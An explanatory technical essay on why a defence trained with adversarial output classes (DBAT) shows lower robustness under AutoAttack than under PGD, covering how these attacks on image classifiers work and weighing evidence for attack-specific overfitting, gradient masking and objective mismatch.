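# Why a defence trained on L-infinity PGD adversarial classes can look weaker under AutoAttack

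## How PGD and AutoAttack measure the same robustness

A neural network image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Small changes to the pixels can alter that prediction while a person still sees the same picture. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a procedure that searches for one is called an attack. Researchers have trained many classifiers to resist such changes, and they judge these defences by attacking them and counting the test images they still classify correctly.

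Projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack, the attacks behind many published robustness figures, estimate the same robustness, but not equally well. PGD changes an image in small steps to increase the classifier's loss. AutoAttack runs four attacks in a row and counts an image as broken if any of them breaks it. Accuracy is usually lower under AutoAttack, and for some defences far lower. Levi and Kontorovich found such a drop in 2023 with a defence that gives PGD examples their own output classes, and proposed that these classes are oriented towards PGD. That explanation does not mean that robustness against PGD and robustness against AutoAttack are two different kinds.

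### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Take an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1 and true class $y$, and write $z_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$. The perturbation set of $x$ contains every image that an attack may put in its place. When the limit applies to each pixel value separately (the L-infinity norm), the set is

$$S(x)=\{x'\in[0,1]^d : |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

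The usual limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. An adversarial example for $x$ is any $x'$ in $S(x)$ whose highest logit belongs to a class other than $y$.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right at every point in their perturbation sets. This definition does not depend on any attack. Robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier gets right, because each perturbation set includes the unperturbed image.

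Researchers use attacks to estimate robust accuracy because they cannot check every allowed perturbation of an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so its perturbation set has up to $2^{3072}$ corners. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench*, a 2021 benchmark of defences, that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. An attack instead searches for one adversarial example. Finding one proves that the image is not robust, but finding none could mean either that the image is robust or that the search was too weak. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certification methods, which prove that no adversarial example exists, give a lower bound, often a very loose one.

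The same definition leads to a way of training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} \ell(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell$ for a loss that is high when the network does badly on $x'$. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the point in the perturbation set with the highest loss. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that keep even that loss low. Each step of adversarial training runs an attack, called the training attack, on a batch of images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the points the attack reached.

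The shortcut has some theoretical support from Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at a true inner maximum is a valid direction for the outer problem. Mądry and colleagues concede that the theorem's conditions fail for ordinary networks, whose activation functions have kinks, and that an attack finds only approximate maxima. But the adversarial loss still fell steadily during their training.

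But the loss can fall at the points an attack finds without falling at the worst points. Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected loss at the worst point of each perturbation set, and $\hat R(\theta,a)$ the expected loss at the points that a particular attack $a$ finds. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the difference, $R(\theta)-\hat R(\theta,a)$, the model's obscurity to $a$. It is large when the model has many adversarial examples that $a$ fails to find. Only $\hat R$ can be computed, so training has to rely on it, and can lower it either by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for $a$ to find.

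### How PGD searches

PGD is an approximate method for the inner maximum. It starts at $x$, or at a random point of $S(x)$, and repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}\,\ell(\theta,x^{t},y)\big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

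Step size and number of steps together limit how far the attack can move a pixel value. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of 2/255. These steps can change a pixel value by at most 14/255, which is enough to move it from its original value to the edge of the allowed range but not from one edge to the other. The network's accuracy was 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty.

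Random restarts also matter, because different starting points can lead to different local maxima. An evaluator can run PGD several times from new random points and count an image as broken if any run succeeds. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon=0.3$, Mądry and colleagues measured the same network's accuracy as 93.2% after one run of 40 steps, 90.4% after 20 runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps.

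PGD can also be untargeted or targeted. Untargeted PGD raises the loss for the true class and accepts any wrong prediction. Targeted PGD picks one wrong class $t$ and steps in the direction that makes $t$ more likely. Trying several targets can succeed where one untargeted run fails, because each target directs the search towards a different part of the decision boundary.

The remaining choice is the loss, and it turns out to matter a good deal. The usual one is cross-entropy:

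$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, every coefficient in this sum is close to 0. For example, if a classifier with three classes produces logits 5, 3 and 1, the first for the true class, its probability for that class is about 0.87 and the gradient is large enough to use. Multiplying all logits by 100 changes no predictions, but it makes the other two probabilities so small that single-precision arithmetic rounds them to exactly zero, which makes the gradient exactly zero too. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still move a pixel when the gradient is tiny, but not when it is exactly zero.

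Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this in a published defence. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and 100 iterations of PGD had almost no effect. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, the classifier's decisions stayed the same, but PGD estimated its robustness much more accurately.

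In 2017, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much better maxima. Later results narrow that conjecture considerably. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. The fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best left the models with an average accuracy of 54.84% when it used cross-entropy and 50.42% when it used a margin loss, which compares the true class's logit with the largest other logit. More than four points of the apparent robustness under cross-entropy were therefore due to the choice of loss.

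### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from two new variants of PGD and two existing attacks, and fixed every setting in advance so that nobody has to tune it for a new defence. In August 2020 they replaced two untargeted attacks with targeted ones. The *AutoAttack* code repository (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists the resulting standard version, and *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, July 2025) gives the same four attacks in the same order.

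| Part | Aim | Uses gradients | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | any wrong class | yes | one run of 100 steps |
| APGD-T (DLR loss) | nine target classes | yes | 100 steps per target |
| FAB-T | nine target classes | yes | 100 steps per target |
| Square | any wrong class | no | up to 5,000 queries |

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, keeps PGD's gradient step and projection, adds some momentum from the previous move, and sets the step size automatically. The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the whole perturbation set in one move. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size was not halved at that last checkpoint. After a halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. With 100 steps, the checkpoints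 fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search moves from a long exploratory phase to increasingly fine local search. APGD-CE applies this scheme to cross-entropy.

APGD-T applies it to a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid the scaling problem. The plain margin loss, $\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$, has the attraction that it is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides that dependence out:

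$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{s_1-s_3},$$

where $s_1\ge s_2\ge s_3\ge\dots$ are the same logits sorted from largest to smallest. For the logits 5, 3 and 1 it equals $-2/4=-0.5$, and for 500, 300 and 100 it is still $-0.5$. The targeted form for a wrong class $t$ is

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{s_1-\tfrac{1}{2}(s_3+s_4)}.$$

APGD-T runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits at the original image. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class, but when a classifier has more than ten classes, the attack leaves some untried. The defence with the vanishing gradients classified 79.67% of images correctly under APGD-CE and 41.16% under APGD-T.

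FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, solves a different problem. PGD looks for any wrong prediction within the limit. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{l\neq y}z_l(x+\delta)\ge z_y(x+\delta),\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, use the gradients at the current point to replace the curved boundary between class $y$ and class $l$ with a flat one. Its L-infinity distance from the current point is

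$$\frac{|z_l-z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_l-\nabla_x z_y\|_1}.$$

FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto this flat boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections, slightly overshooting. The weighting keeps the search near the original image. Once the prediction flips, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and repeats the search to find smaller perturbations. An image counts as broken if the smallest perturbation found is within $\varepsilon$. FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all logits by a constant doesn't affect it because the constant cancels in the fraction.

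Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses only the classifier's scores, so flat or misleading gradients do not affect it. It is a random search that makes a random change and keeps it only if it shrinks the margin between the true class's score and the highest other score. The L-infinity version starts by shifting vertical stripes, one pixel wide, by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ in each colour channel. It then picks squares at random positions and sets a new shift for each channel, the same across the whole square. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. Almost every pixel value sits at one of its two limits, so the search moves between corners of the perturbation set.

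AutoAttack runs its four parts in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The final accuracy counts only images that none of the four broke, so it can be lower than the accuracy under any single part. For a defence that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020, the four parts on their own left accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, while the combination left 18.50% because the parts broke different images. The 79.28% under FAB is the defence's natural accuracy, which means FAB broke no images. The claim by FAB's inventors that it is robust to misleading gradients therefore does not hold for every model.

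Two of AutoAttack's four attacks, APGD-CE and APGD-T, are PGD with a better step-size rule and, in APGD-T's case, a better loss function. On many models, these two account for nearly all of AutoAttack's successes. Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against three strong defences and one that relies on obstructing gradients. On the strongest defence, in one typical configuration, APGD-CE succeeded on 28.6% of images, APGD-T raised the total to 32.2%, and FAB and Square added nothing. On the gradient-obstructing model, APGD-CE and APGD-T together succeeded on 75.6%, FAB again added nothing, and Square raised the total to 86.5%. Comparing PGD with AutoAttack is therefore partly a comparison between versions of PGD. If a defence's accuracy is ten points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, most of the difference may come from APGD. In that case, calling the defence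 oriented towards PGD explains little without specifying the version of PGD and its loss function.

### What a gap between the two figures means

Suppose we test a classifier on 100 images. It classifies 55 correctly under PGD and 40 under AutoAttack, which searches the same perturbation sets. PGD has therefore broken 45 images and AutoAttack 60, counting any that the classifier got wrong before perturbation. If AutoAttack's 60 include all of PGD's 45, AutoAttack broke 15 images that PGD did not. If AutoAttack missed three of PGD's 45, that number rises to 18, and only 37 images are classified correctly under both attacks. Either way, PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 15 images, and those examples lie inside the perturbation sets it searched.

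The classifier's 55% accuracy under PGD and 40% under AutoAttack are both upper bounds on the same robust accuracy, and 55% is the looser bound. With a loss of 1 for each error, AutoAttack shows that the risk is at least 0.60, while PGD found 0.45. The classifier's obscurity to PGD, which is Uesato and colleagues' term for the risk that PGD fails to find, is therefore at least 0.15.

The 40% may also be too high. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on the Xiao defence with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%, from 18.50% under AutoAttack.

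This reasoning holds only if both attacks use the same classifier, test images and perturbation set, so it fails when the norms differ. AutoAttack also has an L2 version, which limits the overall length of the perturbation, to 0.5 in the usual CIFAR-10 setting. Neither the L-infinity set nor the L2 set contains the other. Shifting every pixel value by 8/255 is allowed under L-infinity but has an L2 length of about 1.74, while changing one pixel value by 0.5 is allowed under L2 but far exceeds the L-infinity limit. If a network trained on L-infinity examples does badly under L2 attacks, the adversarial examples may lie outside the set its training attack could search. That is a real weakness, but it doesn't show whether PGD searched the L-infinity set well.

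### Three causes of a gap

Some of any gap between PGD and AutoAttack results may arise because AutoAttack uses more computation. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses a common PGD setting of ten steps of 2/255 with five restarts, which takes about 100 forward and backward passes per image. Melis and colleagues counted nearly 7,000 passes per image for the full AutoAttack on their strongest model. One of Pang's baseline networks had 53.58% accuracy under PGD and 48.51% under AutoAttack, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 5% of the test images. The extra computation could explain a gap of that size, but larger gaps need another explanation, and there are three causes to distinguish.

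Attack-specific overfitting is the explanation closest to the idea of classes oriented towards PGD. The network learns to resist the points that the training attack reaches but still misclassifies others in the perturbation set. Its gradients may still be informative, so an attack that starts elsewhere or maximises a different loss can find those points. If this is the cause, training on a wider range of attack points should shrink the gap.

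With gradient masking, adversarial examples exist, but the loss gradients do not lead to them because they are missing, too small to use, or noisy. Changing where PGD starts helps little if the gradients point in bad directions everywhere. Two warning signs are a gradient-free attack that beats the gradient-based ones, as Square did on the Xiao defence, and a PGD result that changes when the logits are rescaled. Uesato and colleagues replaced exact gradients with estimates from finite random changes to the image. This reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence that cleans up images before classifying them, from 75% to below 10%, while the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network barely moved from 47%.

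Objective mismatch means that an attack can improve the quantity it optimises without causing a wrong final prediction. Cross-entropy has a mild form of this problem. Suppose that a ten-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.30 at one point and spreads the rest evenly. The prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy is 1.20. At another point the true class gets 0.45 and one wrong class gets 0.50, so the prediction is wrong even though the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first point and fail. With ten classes, cross-entropy guarantees an error only above $\ln 10\approx 2.30$. Defences with extra output classes can make the mismatch much worse, since an attack may push an image into a class that the defence later maps back to the correct one. Square uses no gradients but can fail in the same way, because it also optimises a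 margin between scores, which may not be the scores that decide the final prediction. The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence to change the final prediction.

Gradient masking and objective mismatch differ in how they would affect an attack that had unlimited computing power and always found the maximum of its loss. This attack would overcome gradient masking, but it could still fail under objective mismatch, because the classifier may be correct at the point where the loss is highest. A defence can have both problems and can also overfit to its training attack.

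## Double-boundary adversarial training, where the explanation was proposed

Adversarial training usually lowers natural accuracy. In *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, Levi and Kontorovich (2023) report that a network with ordinary training classified 95.43% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the same architecture reached only 85.10% after standard adversarial training. They attributed the drop to the way standard adversarial training labels a perturbed cat as "cat", which makes the network fit clean and perturbed cats inside one boundary. They instead gave perturbed cats their own class and called the method double-boundary adversarial training (DBAT). They wanted to add a useful amount of robustness while losing little natural accuracy, and they state that they were not competing with the most robust models.

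### How DBAT trains and predicts

For a dataset with $C$ classes, numbered from 0 to $C-1$, a DBAT network has $2C$ outputs. Output $y$ is for clean images of class $y$. Output $y+C$ is the adversarial class, for adversarial examples made from images of class $y$. For CIFAR-10, that makes twenty outputs. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images with their labels $y$.
2. For each image, pick a random target from the $2C$ outputs, leaving out $y$ and $y+C$.
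3. Run ten steps of targeted L-infinity PGD towards that target, with a step size of 1/255 and a limit of 8/255.
4. Give the perturbed copy the label $y+C$.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the clean images and the perturbed copies together.

Random targets are useful because an untargeted attack succeeds with any output other than $y$, so it might just push the image into $y+C$, which the network should predict for it anyway. Levi and Kontorovich also expected random targets to give more varied examples, because untargeted attacks on a class may keep ending up in the same small regions. But the training points still cover only a small part of each perturbation set. If PGD starts at the original image, eight steps in one direction take a pixel value to the limit, which leaves two steps for changing direction.

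At inference, the network returns a probability $v_i$ for each of its $2C$ outputs. The merging rule takes the larger probability in each pair and predicts the class with the highest result:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{0\le i<C}\ \max(v_i,\,v_{i+C}).$$

Suppose a network for cats, dogs and ships gives a picture the probabilities 0.05 for cat, 0.30 for dog, 0.05 for ship, 0.35 for adversarial cat, 0.20 for adversarial dog and 0.05 for adversarial ship. Adversarial cat has the highest probability, so the prediction is cat. If the rule instead added each class's probability to that of its adversarial version, the prediction would be dog, with 0.50 against 0.40 for cat. The defender can change the rule without retraining the network, so a robustness figure for DBAT always applies to a specific combination of network and merging rule.

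Levi and Kontorovich support the method with an argument from learning theory. Take a classifier with $k$ classes and $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference between its error on new examples and its error on the training examples is at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{V+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

for every class, where $c$ is a constant and $V$, the VC dimension, measures how complicated the class boundaries can be. If each class is a union of two simpler parts with half the complexity, splitting the classes replaces the numerator with $V/2+\log(2k/\delta)$. With $k=10$, $V=1000$ and $\delta=0.05$, that lowers the bound by about 29%. Doubling the number of classes costs very little, because it only enters through a logarithm.

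The argument assumes that the adversary fixed its way of perturbing images before seeing any data, so that all adversarial examples come from one unchanging distribution. Levi and Kontorovich concede that this is not entirely realistic. An evaluator who replaces PGD with AutoAttack changes the distribution, so the bound no longer applies.

### Results on three datasets

Levi and Kontorovich tested DBAT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). They used a wide residual network for the CIFAR datasets and a smaller residual network for SVHN. All accuracies are percentages averaged over five runs.

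| Dataset | Natural accuracy, ordinary training | Natural accuracy, DBAT | DBAT under PGD | DBAT under AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.43 | 95.01 | 54.61 | 40.08 | 14.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.30 | 75.18 | 27.22 | 18.17 | 9.05 |
| SVHN | 96.85 | 96.86 | 49.31 | 40.49 | 8.82 |

DBAT keeps nearly all of the natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and loses about four points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack broke at least 27% of the images that the model still classified correctly under PGD. The figure is 18% on SVHN and 33% on CIFAR-100, so CIFAR-100 has the largest relative drop, with a nine-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy.

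The PGD figures come from 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and 100 steps on the other datasets. Running PGD for longer barely strengthens the attack. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 54.25% on CIFAR-10, 26.67% on CIFAR-100 and 48.58% on SVHN, still 14.17, 8.50 and 8.09 points higher than under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's advantage therefore doesn't come only from taking more steps of the same kind.

### The explanation, written out as premises

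Levi and Kontorovich attribute the difference to the adversarial classes, which come from L-infinity PGD and are therefore "oriented towards PGD adversaries". Levi and Kontorovich (2024) kept that sentence unchanged in the version of the paper published by the USENIX Security conference. It is short, and it leaves some steps unstated. As an argument, it needs these premises:

- The network learns its adversarial classes only from points that L-infinity PGD reaches.
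- AutoAttack reaches other points in the same perturbation sets.
- The network misclassifies those points because it saw nothing like them in training.

The claim about training data is true by construction. The claim that AutoAttack reaches other points is also true in the sense that it finds errors PGD missed, but it is less clear how different those points are. APGD-T, one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, is targeted like DBAT's training attack, so in that respect it is closer to the training attack than untargeted PGD is.

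Under gradient masking or objective mismatch, the network would also misclassify points that PGD did not find. The explanation is a case of attack-specific overfitting because it attributes these errors to a lack of similar training examples.

Other researchers have said similar things about defences without adversarial classes. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) says the training examples of several such methods may be "overly tailored to PGD" and too weak to give robustness against AutoAttack. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) says more generally that training on examples from a particular attack can lead to overfitting to that type of attack. But being tailored to PGD and being too weak are different faults, because a weak training attack can leave a network vulnerable even to a longer run of the same attack.

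### What should follow if the explanation is right

If the network has specialised in L-infinity PGD, DBAT should do best against that attack. Its advantage over other defences should shrink, or become a disadvantage, as attacks become less like the one it trained on.

Training on PGD examples is not enough to produce a gap the size of DBAT's. Standard adversarial training also learns only from PGD points, yet Levi and Kontorovich list its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 54.46% under PGD and 51.52% under AutoAttack, a gap of about three points. The premises don't require extra classes, so they imply that this gap should be large too.

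This objection doesn't rule out a narrower version of the explanation. Perhaps separate classes encourage the network to learn what a PGD perturbation looks like, whereas standard adversarial training makes it ignore the perturbation. Levi and Kontorovich drew two-dimensional maps of DBAT's logits and found that clean images and PGD examples hardly mix, even within one original class, so the network does tell them apart. If a different attack produced a perturbed cat that the network did not recognise as an adversarial cat, the prediction would depend more on the original-class outputs, whose training examples were all clean. A network trained only on clean images had 0% accuracy under PGD. This mechanism is plausible, but the maps contain no AutoAttack examples, so they don't show whether it happens.

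Finally, training on more varied points, or on points closer to AutoAttack's, should raise AutoAttack accuracy towards PGD accuracy. Levi and Kontorovich retrained DBAT with other choices of PGD target, and AutoAttack accuracy rose with some and fell with others.

### The evidence from other attacks

As evidence, Levi and Kontorovich point to attacks that were not used in DBAT's training. They write that DBAT's results are good against attacks such as Carlini-Wagner but better against PGD under the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. The L2 limit was the usual 0.5, and the L1 limit, which applies to the sum of all changes to pixel values, was 12. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses a margin loss within the usual L-infinity limit. Its results are reported by number of steps, which suggests that it is PGD with a different loss.

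The table compares DBAT with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Every attack except AutoAttack ran for 100 steps.

| Attack | DBAT | Standard adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural accuracy) | 95.01 | 85.10 | +9.91 |
| L-infinity PGD | 54.91 | 54.46 | +0.45 |
| L2 PGD | 76.45 | 63.77 | +12.68 |
| L1 PGD | 77.74 | 59.94 | +17.80 |
| L-infinity Carlini-Wagner | 55.38 | 54.03 | +1.35 |
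| L-infinity DeepFool | 81.65 | 67.29 | +14.36 |
| AutoAttack | 40.08 | 51.52 | −11.44 |

DBAT's smallest gain, 0.45 points, is against L-infinity PGD, the attack used to make its training examples. Its gain against Carlini-Wagner is slightly larger, and its accuracy is also higher under that attack than under PGD. A network that had specialised in L-infinity PGD should show the opposite pattern. The gain against PGD also disappears when the attack is extended to 1,000 steps, where DBAT had 54.25% accuracy and standard adversarial training had 54.40%.

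Standard adversarial training loses only about three points under AutoAttack, but it should lose heavily if it also specialises in PGD. This counts against the possible reply that it is a poor comparison because the two specialisations cancel out.

DBAT classifies 9.91 percentage points more of the unperturbed images correctly than the other network, so most of its 12.68-point lead under L2 PGD exists before the attack. That lead supports the explanation less than its size suggests. Under L1 PGD the lead is about eight points larger than on unperturbed images, which is stronger evidence for the explanation.

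Those attacks had not converged, however. Under L2 PGD, DBAT's accuracy was 81.74% after 20 steps, 79.63% after 40, 78.34% after 60, 77.47% after 80 and 76.45% after 100. It lost 1.02 points in the last 20 steps and 0.87 in the 20 before that, so the decline was not slowing by the end. Under L1 PGD, DBAT lost 0.69 points in the last 20 steps and standard adversarial training lost 1.84. Levi and Kontorovich give no step size for either attack. The 100-step figures are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but nobody can tell from them how large DBAT's lead would be after a thorough search.

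Another problem with L1 PGD is that its established versions neglect the limits on pixel values, which Croce and Hein (2021) showed makes them suboptimal. An allowed image has to satisfy the L1 limit and also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. An attack that handles the two conditions separately can use part of the allowed L1 change to push values past 0 or 1, and clipping then removes that part. Croce and Hein built an L1 attack that respects both conditions and concluded that earlier work had overestimated L1 robustness. Levi and Kontorovich do not mention this attack, so DBAT's 18-point gain may partly reflect a weak attack.

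Even a reliable gain under L1 or L2 would be only indirect evidence about the gap, which concerns errors inside the L-infinity set. The gain could arise because DBAT has learned something general about gradient-sign and similar steps, or equally because the network handles small or sparse changes well, regardless of the attack.

DeepFool approximates the decision boundary with a flat one and steps towards it, as FAB does but PGD does not. If DBAT were oriented towards PGD, it should not gain 14 points under DeepFool. But DeepFool is a weak test. Standard adversarial training stayed at 67.29% accuracy from the fifth step to the hundredth, and DBAT lost less than half a point over the same steps. Under the L2 version, standard adversarial training still had 84.44% accuracy, less than a point below its natural accuracy. The DeepFool results contradict the pattern that Levi and Kontorovich describe,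 but they don't prove that DBAT resists attacks of this type.

The Carlini-Wagner result is more informative because it helps narrow down what AutoAttack does differently. If the attack is PGD with a margin loss, then replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss does not find the missing adversarial examples, since accuracy stays at about 55%. The cause could then be AutoAttack's step sizes, targets or gradient-free search.

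### What the attacker knows about the merging rule

DBAT's extra outputs make an objective mismatch possible. If an attack's objective uses all twenty outputs, moving a picture from cat to adversarial cat can count as a success, although the merging rule then turns the prediction back into cat.

Levi and Kontorovich measured the effect by running AutoAttack for attackers with different knowledge. One attacker knows the network's weights but ignores the merging rule. Another knows that the defender uses a merging rule but has to guess which one, for example a maximum, a mean or a sum. The fully informed attacker knows the rule and attacks the merged classes. All the AutoAttack figures given so far are for the fully informed attacker.

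| Attacker | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the merging rule | 50.31 | 23.16 | 56.60 |
| Guesses the merging rule | 47.82 | 20.87 | 48.58 |
| Knows the merging rule | 40.08 | 18.17 | 40.49 |

Every row uses the same network and perturbation sets, so the true robust accuracy is also the same. Ignoring the merging rule makes DBAT look 10 points more robust on CIFAR-10 and 16 points more robust on SVHN. An evaluator who ran AutoAttack on the unmerged outputs would have found a CIFAR-10 gap of only 4.3 points, and might never have looked for an explanation. On SVHN, the same evaluation would give an AutoAttack accuracy of 56.60%, higher than the 49.31% under PGD with the merging rule, because AutoAttack is the stronger attack here only when it targets the merged outputs.

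AutoAttack's design can make the mismatch worse. Its targeted attacks try nine classes, which is enough for CIFAR-10's merged classes but not for twenty separate outputs. They leave ten of the nineteen outputs besides $y$ untried and may waste one of the nine attempts on $y+C$. If AutoAttack also measures success on the unmerged outputs, it doesn't run its later attacks on an image once the image is classified as $y+C$. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) gives a mismatch of this kind as the reason AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of other defences with extra classes.

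When Levi and Kontorovich changed the defender's rule and told the attacker, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 39.81% with a sum and 39.93% with a mean, almost the same as with the maximum. The three rules therefore seem about equally hard to attack, so it is a little puzzling that accuracy was nearly eight points higher, at 47.82%, when the attacker had to guess the rule. They do not say which rule the attacker guessed, which makes the 47.82% figure hard to interpret.

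Objective mismatch in AutoAttack makes AutoAttack accuracy too high and the gap too small, so it cannot explain why the fully informed AutoAttack does so much better than PGD, unless PGD was optimising a worse objective. But Levi and Kontorovich state that their PGD attacker also knew the rule.

Some other attacks in the paper ignored the rule and were far weaker than PGD. One maximised the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the network's output probabilities change, and left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 85.9% after 500 steps. An attack on the logits left 84.5%, and one on the network's internal features left 86.8%. PGD within the same limit brought accuracy down to about 55%, so the results that Levi and Kontorovich call impressive are better evidence that the attacks had the wrong objective than that the defence is strong. Moving an image from cat to adversarial cat changes the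 output probabilities a great deal without causing an error.

### How much weight the adversarial classes get

Levi and Kontorovich also changed how much the perturbed copies count in training. The loss for an image $x$ and its perturbed copy $x'$ is, in effect,

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\,\ell(x',y+C),$$

and the results above use $\lambda=1$. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for other values, with AutoAttack knowing the merging rule.

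| $\lambda$ | AutoAttack accuracy | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.40 | 96.81 |
| 0.2 | 20.50 | 96.58 |
| 0.5 | 34.56 | 95.70 |
| 1 | 40.08 | 95.01 |
| 2 | 42.97 | 93.52 |
| 4 | 44.47 | 93.24 |
| 6 | 44.80 | 92.76 |
| 8 | 45.91 | 92.56 |

Across the table, AutoAttack accuracy rises by 27.5 points and natural accuracy falls by 4.25 points. Training began to diverge above $\lambda=10$. The training attack was always random-target L-infinity PGD with ten steps. More weight on PGD examples therefore made the network much more robust to AutoAttack, although it never trained on AutoAttack examples.

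This counts against a strong version of the explanation. If the adversarial classes were specific to PGD, putting more weight on them should mainly improve PGD accuracy. Instead, much of what the network learns from PGD points carries over to the points AutoAttack finds. The results suggest that part of DBAT's weakness at $\lambda=1$ comes from the low weight on the adversarial classes, which was needed to reach 95% natural accuracy.

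The table doesn't show how the gap changes with $\lambda$, because Levi and Kontorovich publish PGD accuracy only for $\lambda=1$. If PGD accuracy stayed at 54.61%, the gap at $\lambda=8$ would be 8.7 points. If it rose by as much as AutoAttack accuracy, the gap would not change, and a milder version of the explanation could still be right. Running PGD on the other seven networks would show which is true.

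Levi and Kontorovich offer a different reason for the low AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100. They suggest that the network has more trouble learning the new boundaries because the dataset's classes are more diverse and have few examples each. This explanation is also about adversarial classes that the network has learned badly, and it makes no reference to which attack made the examples.

### Numerical checks and the missing breakdown

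The remaining possible explanation is gradient masking. The merging rule could cause it, because the attack's loss takes the logarithm of the larger softmax probability in each pair, and that logarithm is not finite if the computer rounds the probability to zero. To check for this, Levi and Kontorovich replaced the maximum with LogSumExp, a smooth function that is numerically safer, and the results stayed within 0.22 points of the originals. They also ran AutoAttack and 20-step PGD with five random restarts, and all results were within 0.2 points.

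The restarts show that the figures are stable, but they are a weaker check than they might appear. Levi and Kontorovich computed the mean and standard deviation over the restarts, whereas the usual method is to count the images that at least one run broke. That count could reveal more, because five runs can have almost the same average accuracy and still break different images.

The LogSumExp check also addresses a subtler problem, which is that the maximum passes a gradient only to the larger output in a pair. Once an attack has lowered the cat output below the adversarial cat output, it gets no gradient for the cat output, and its next steps may raise that output again. LogSumExp passes gradients to both. Since it made almost no difference, this back-and-forth is probably not what held PGD back, at least on the dataset tested, which the paper does not name.

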